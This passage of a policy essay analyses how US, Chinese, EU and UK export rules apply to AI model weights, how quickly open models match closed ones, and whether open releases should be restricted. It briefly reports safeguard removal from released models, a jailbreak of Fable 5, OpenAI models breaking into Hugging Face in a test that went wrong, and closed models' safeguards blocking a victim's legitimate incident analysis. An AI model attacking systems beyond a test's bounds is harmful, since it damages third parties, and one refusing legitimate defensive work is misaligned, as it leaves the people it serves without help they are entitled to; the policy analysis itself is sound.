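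The table compares the four systems for a model large enough to meet China's tests, assuming an ordinary commercial customer and no prohibited use.

| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | No license needed unless BIS sends a letter | Registration for a sale or license now; an export license under the draft | No authorization needed unless authorities inform the exporter or a member state adds a control | No license needed unless the government informs the exporter |
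| Open release | Outside the EAR | Registration now; an automatic license under the draft; weights already public are excluded | No authorization needed while weights are unlisted | No license needed while weights are unlisted; statute limits controls on publication |
| Hosted access from abroad | Probably not an export, though Commerce assumed otherwise in June 2026 | Not an export of the model under the draft | Probably not an export | Probably not an export |
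| Disclosure to a foreign national at home | Deemed export if weights are technology, but usually no license needed | Not among the listed registration cases | Not an export | Not controlled, outside narrow weapons cases |

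## What can controls on weights achieve in practice?

A license requirement constrains people who would comply with it, which includes most companies that sell or move closed weights but few of the others who could spread a dangerous model. Such a model can reach someone who would misuse it by four main routes: its developer transfers the closed weights, a thief takes them, that person uses the model over the internet, or somebody publishes the weights.

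### Sale and transfer

Licensing is most useful when a company plans to hand over closed weights. An article in the online journal Just Security explains that whoever holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. The developer cannot cut off the recipient's access later, so any check has to come before the transfer. Each transfer also has a named recipient whom officials can investigate.

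The check covers only the first recipient. After a lawful sale, the German manufacturer in the earlier example can pass the file on, and American officials may never hear of it. A developer also has commercial reasons not to give its best weights to strangers, so a license requirement will often forbid a sale that the company would have refused anyway. The requirement probably matters more for data centers abroad, where a developer wants to keep its own copies and officials may think the site is too easy to break into.

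### Theft

Someone who steals model weights will not apply for a license to export them. Taking the stolen weights out of the country may be an additional crime, but that will do little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never expects to be tried in the United States.

A control can reduce theft indirectly by making security a condition of permission. License Exception AIA in the diffusion rule did this by requiring dedicated machines and capping outgoing data. But those conditions protected only the copies that companies sent under the exception. The rule required no extra security from a developer that kept its weights in California, though its servers were the most obvious target. The EU's AI Act is better designed in this respect, because its security duty doesn't depend on an export.

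Export law might also make stolen weights harder to use. The ban on dealing in illegally exported items would keep a law-abiding cloud provider from knowingly hosting stolen weights. This could hinder a criminal gang, which may not own enough chips to run a very large model, but a government that steals the weights probably has enough chips to run the model itself.

### Hosted access

The provider of a hosted model can already refuse customers, watch for misuse and close accounts. A license requirement adds the government's judgment about who the customers should be. The legal basis for such a requirement is doubtful, and a provider that doesn't know its users' nationality can comply only by cutting off all of them.

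It would also do little against covert distillation, because a company that hides its identity won't apply for a license. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale, Uren reports. According to The Decoder, Kratsios named Anthropic's Fable as a source of training data for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Uren cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

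If Moonshot did distill Fable, it did not copy all of the model's abilities. In a joint British and American test that NIST published in July, models tried to attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. That would fit with how Fable 5 worked, since Anthropic's software passed certain cybersecurity questions to a different model. If so, the safeguards did more to keep dangerous abilities from being copied than a license requirement could have.

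### Open release

American law doesn't require a license to publish model weights, and a license requirement would help only before the weights are first uploaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove a released model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found that removing safeguards is quick and easy.

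An American requirement also would not bind a Chinese developer. The Chinese government decides whether Moonshot needs permission to publish its next model, and it has so far drafted an automatic license for such releases.

### How soon is an equal model free to download?

A control on closed weights can keep an ability from people only until they can download an open model that has it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on December 3, 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each leading open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score, then counted the days since.

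The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The gap has since grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Closed developers may also have reached that level privately before releasing anything, which would make the true gap longer.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 with a score of 323. The first public closed model to reach that level was Fable 5, which came out 177 days before Raschka's count. Fable 5 must have scored below 337, since Fable 5.1 was the first to match Kimi, so Ergo is less than 14 points behind Fable 5. Less than six months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreigners from using Fable 5, an American company could publish a model with roughly the same general ability without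 a license.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. In July CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That same month, AISI put the gap in cyber abilities alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. In October, Barry estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on GLM-5.3. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither finished the hardest one.

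| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months at release of the weights |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
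| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open model lags the best closed one by 4.4 months, which means the closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the closed model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the open one does so on tasks that take about seven.

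If Lutnick had kept the June order in force and it had worked perfectly, it would have kept Mythos 5's level of cyber ability from foreigners for 145 days by AISI's measure, until Moonshot published the weights of its own model. That delay could still be useful, because companies with early access to a strong model can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Closed models have also improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A control can keep delaying access to the newest abilities, but each one becomes freely available a few months later.

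### What happened after the June shutdown?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after Lutnick's letter, under a license that lets anyone use and share it. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to American policy.

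That is plausible for the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight, so the releases show that substitutes were nearly ready, not that the order produced them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. An eighteen-day shutdown can explain little of a change that had been under way for so long. The shutdown may have made foreign customers more wary of depending on American models, which is the stronger part of their argument, but the traffic figures don't measure that.

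GLM-5.2 was a better substitute for some tasks than for others. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The reported bypass of Fable 5 had also involved finding vulnerabilities. But GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 of the 32-step network attack. People who wanted help finding bugs therefore had a free alternative within a day, but it could not carry out a whole attack by itself.

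*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as evidence that the order was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. But Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier and made commitments about future models, so competition may not have been the reason.

Substitution can also make misuse harder to control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. A customer who switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded model no longer has a provider that can detect misuse and close the account.

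Defenders benefit from the same freedom. When OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. The closed models' safeguards blocked the work, Uren writes, because the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

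### Where could a control still work?

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint is something that few people supply and users can't do without. A published file meets neither condition, since anyone who has it can supply it to others.

The machines that make advanced chips are a better target for export controls. In Just Security, Schiffer writes that controls on them still impose real costs and delays, though he doubts that export controls can any longer determine who leads in AI. Controls on finished chips are more contested. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), there is evidence that these controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open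 models. American policy on chips has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, while interest in restricting remote access to such chips grew in Congress.

Controls on chips and cloud computing limit how many copies of an open model someone can run, more than whether they can run one. A model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each needs 2 terabytes of memory for its weights, the capacity of 25 H100 chips, plus some working memory. The November 2026 data-center rule applies to a Chinese customer only above roughly 760 H100s. A customer just below that threshold could run a couple of dozen copies. That limit constrains a company serving millions of people, but not a small team of hackers.

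The International Center for Law & Economics instead favors controls on cloud services, programming interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools. These controls suit hosted models, whose providers can see what customers are doing. They are much less effective against someone running a downloaded model on private machines.

For a model that is not yet public, the point at which to control the spread of its weights is the developer's decision to publish them. Export law could restrict that decision only if BIS narrowed the exclusion for published material.

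### Should the government stop dangerous open releases?

On July 24, 2026, about 270 companies and organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and argue that open weights let businesses adapt models without depending on one provider and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. The Hugging Face case supports the point about defenders. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on other companies' models, so they would lose money if open releases stopped.

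The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This demand is the weakest part of the letter. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is often reasonable with a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it, but with an open model it may be too late to do anything by the time harm is demonstrated.

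Some of the pressure for a ban is also commercial. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Ball objects to open models mainly on economic grounds, arguing that they discourage investment in more advanced ones. The center rejects this argument and wants the government to drop export controls that don't work.

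The safety argument for stopping a release doesn't depend on anyone's profits. AISI warned in July that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. If a model could help a small group shut down a power grid, helping start-ups compete would do little to offset that harm. AISI also acknowledges benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open models, but he expects both governments to restrict the most capable ones soon. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

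At present, a general American ban on releasing open models would prevent very little. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so blocking Ergo would have left a stronger model available to everyone. The case for a ban would be much stronger if an American developer were about to publish the first open model with some dangerous ability, or if China had begun refusing licenses for its own models. A rule that blocked only releases posing a serious danger beyond that of models people could already download would cover those cases and still allow most open models.

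### Can export law stop deployment at home?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was asked in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said they were. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on exporting encryption. He also said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and handles its relations with the laboratories, so companies have reason to take the remark seriously.

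Encryption is an awkward precedent for Michael, because the old controls never stopped companies from selling strong encryption to Americans. Congress also did not include keeping companies in line among the purposes of export controls. If BIS sent another letter after a public dispute, the developer could cite Michael's remark as evidence of retaliation.

The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers start verifying their users' nationality, a similar order will leave a model running for everyone it doesn't cover. BIS could not then use export law to shut the model down entirely, even if it was as dangerous to Americans as to anyone else.

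An order could still put heavy pressure on a developer by cutting off its foreign customers and staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the engineers. They overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, but losing even a fifth of a team would be disruptive.

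The government also limited the domestic release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 just by asking. Officials wanted time to assess the model, and OpenAI opened it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A request works only while the company agrees to it, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models. They say the administration "invoked exactly that authority" days later, but no such authority existed, and Lutnick used rules written for exports. A law of the kind Amodei described would apply to deployments in the United States as well as abroad, and would restrict models based on whether they were safe rather than who was using them.

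### When nobody can verify that a model is safe

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and neither its own staff nor the government's testers can establish whether it is safe to release. Licensing suits this situation in one respect, because the applicant has to persuade the government, so BIS can refuse while doubts remain. But BIS mostly reviews the recipient and the intended use. A reputable Norwegian company with an ordinary business purpose would look like an excellent recipient, even if the model might be unsafe in anyone's hands. The developer could meanwhile offer the model to Americans or publish the weights.

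It would make more sense to be strictest about releases that nobody can undo. Anthropic switched off two hosted models in under ninety minutes, so a developer that offers a model whose risks are uncertain to a few known customers, with monitoring, can still withdraw it, which is impossible once the weights are published. Before an open release, testers should also examine the model with its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning for misuse, since some users will do both.

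American export law currently does almost the opposite. In June the government used it against a deployment that the provider could reverse, while the regulations do not restrict open releases. For now, the developer decides whether to release the weights. If the testers are still unsure when they finish, the sensible course is to keep the weights closed, at least until equally capable ones are public.
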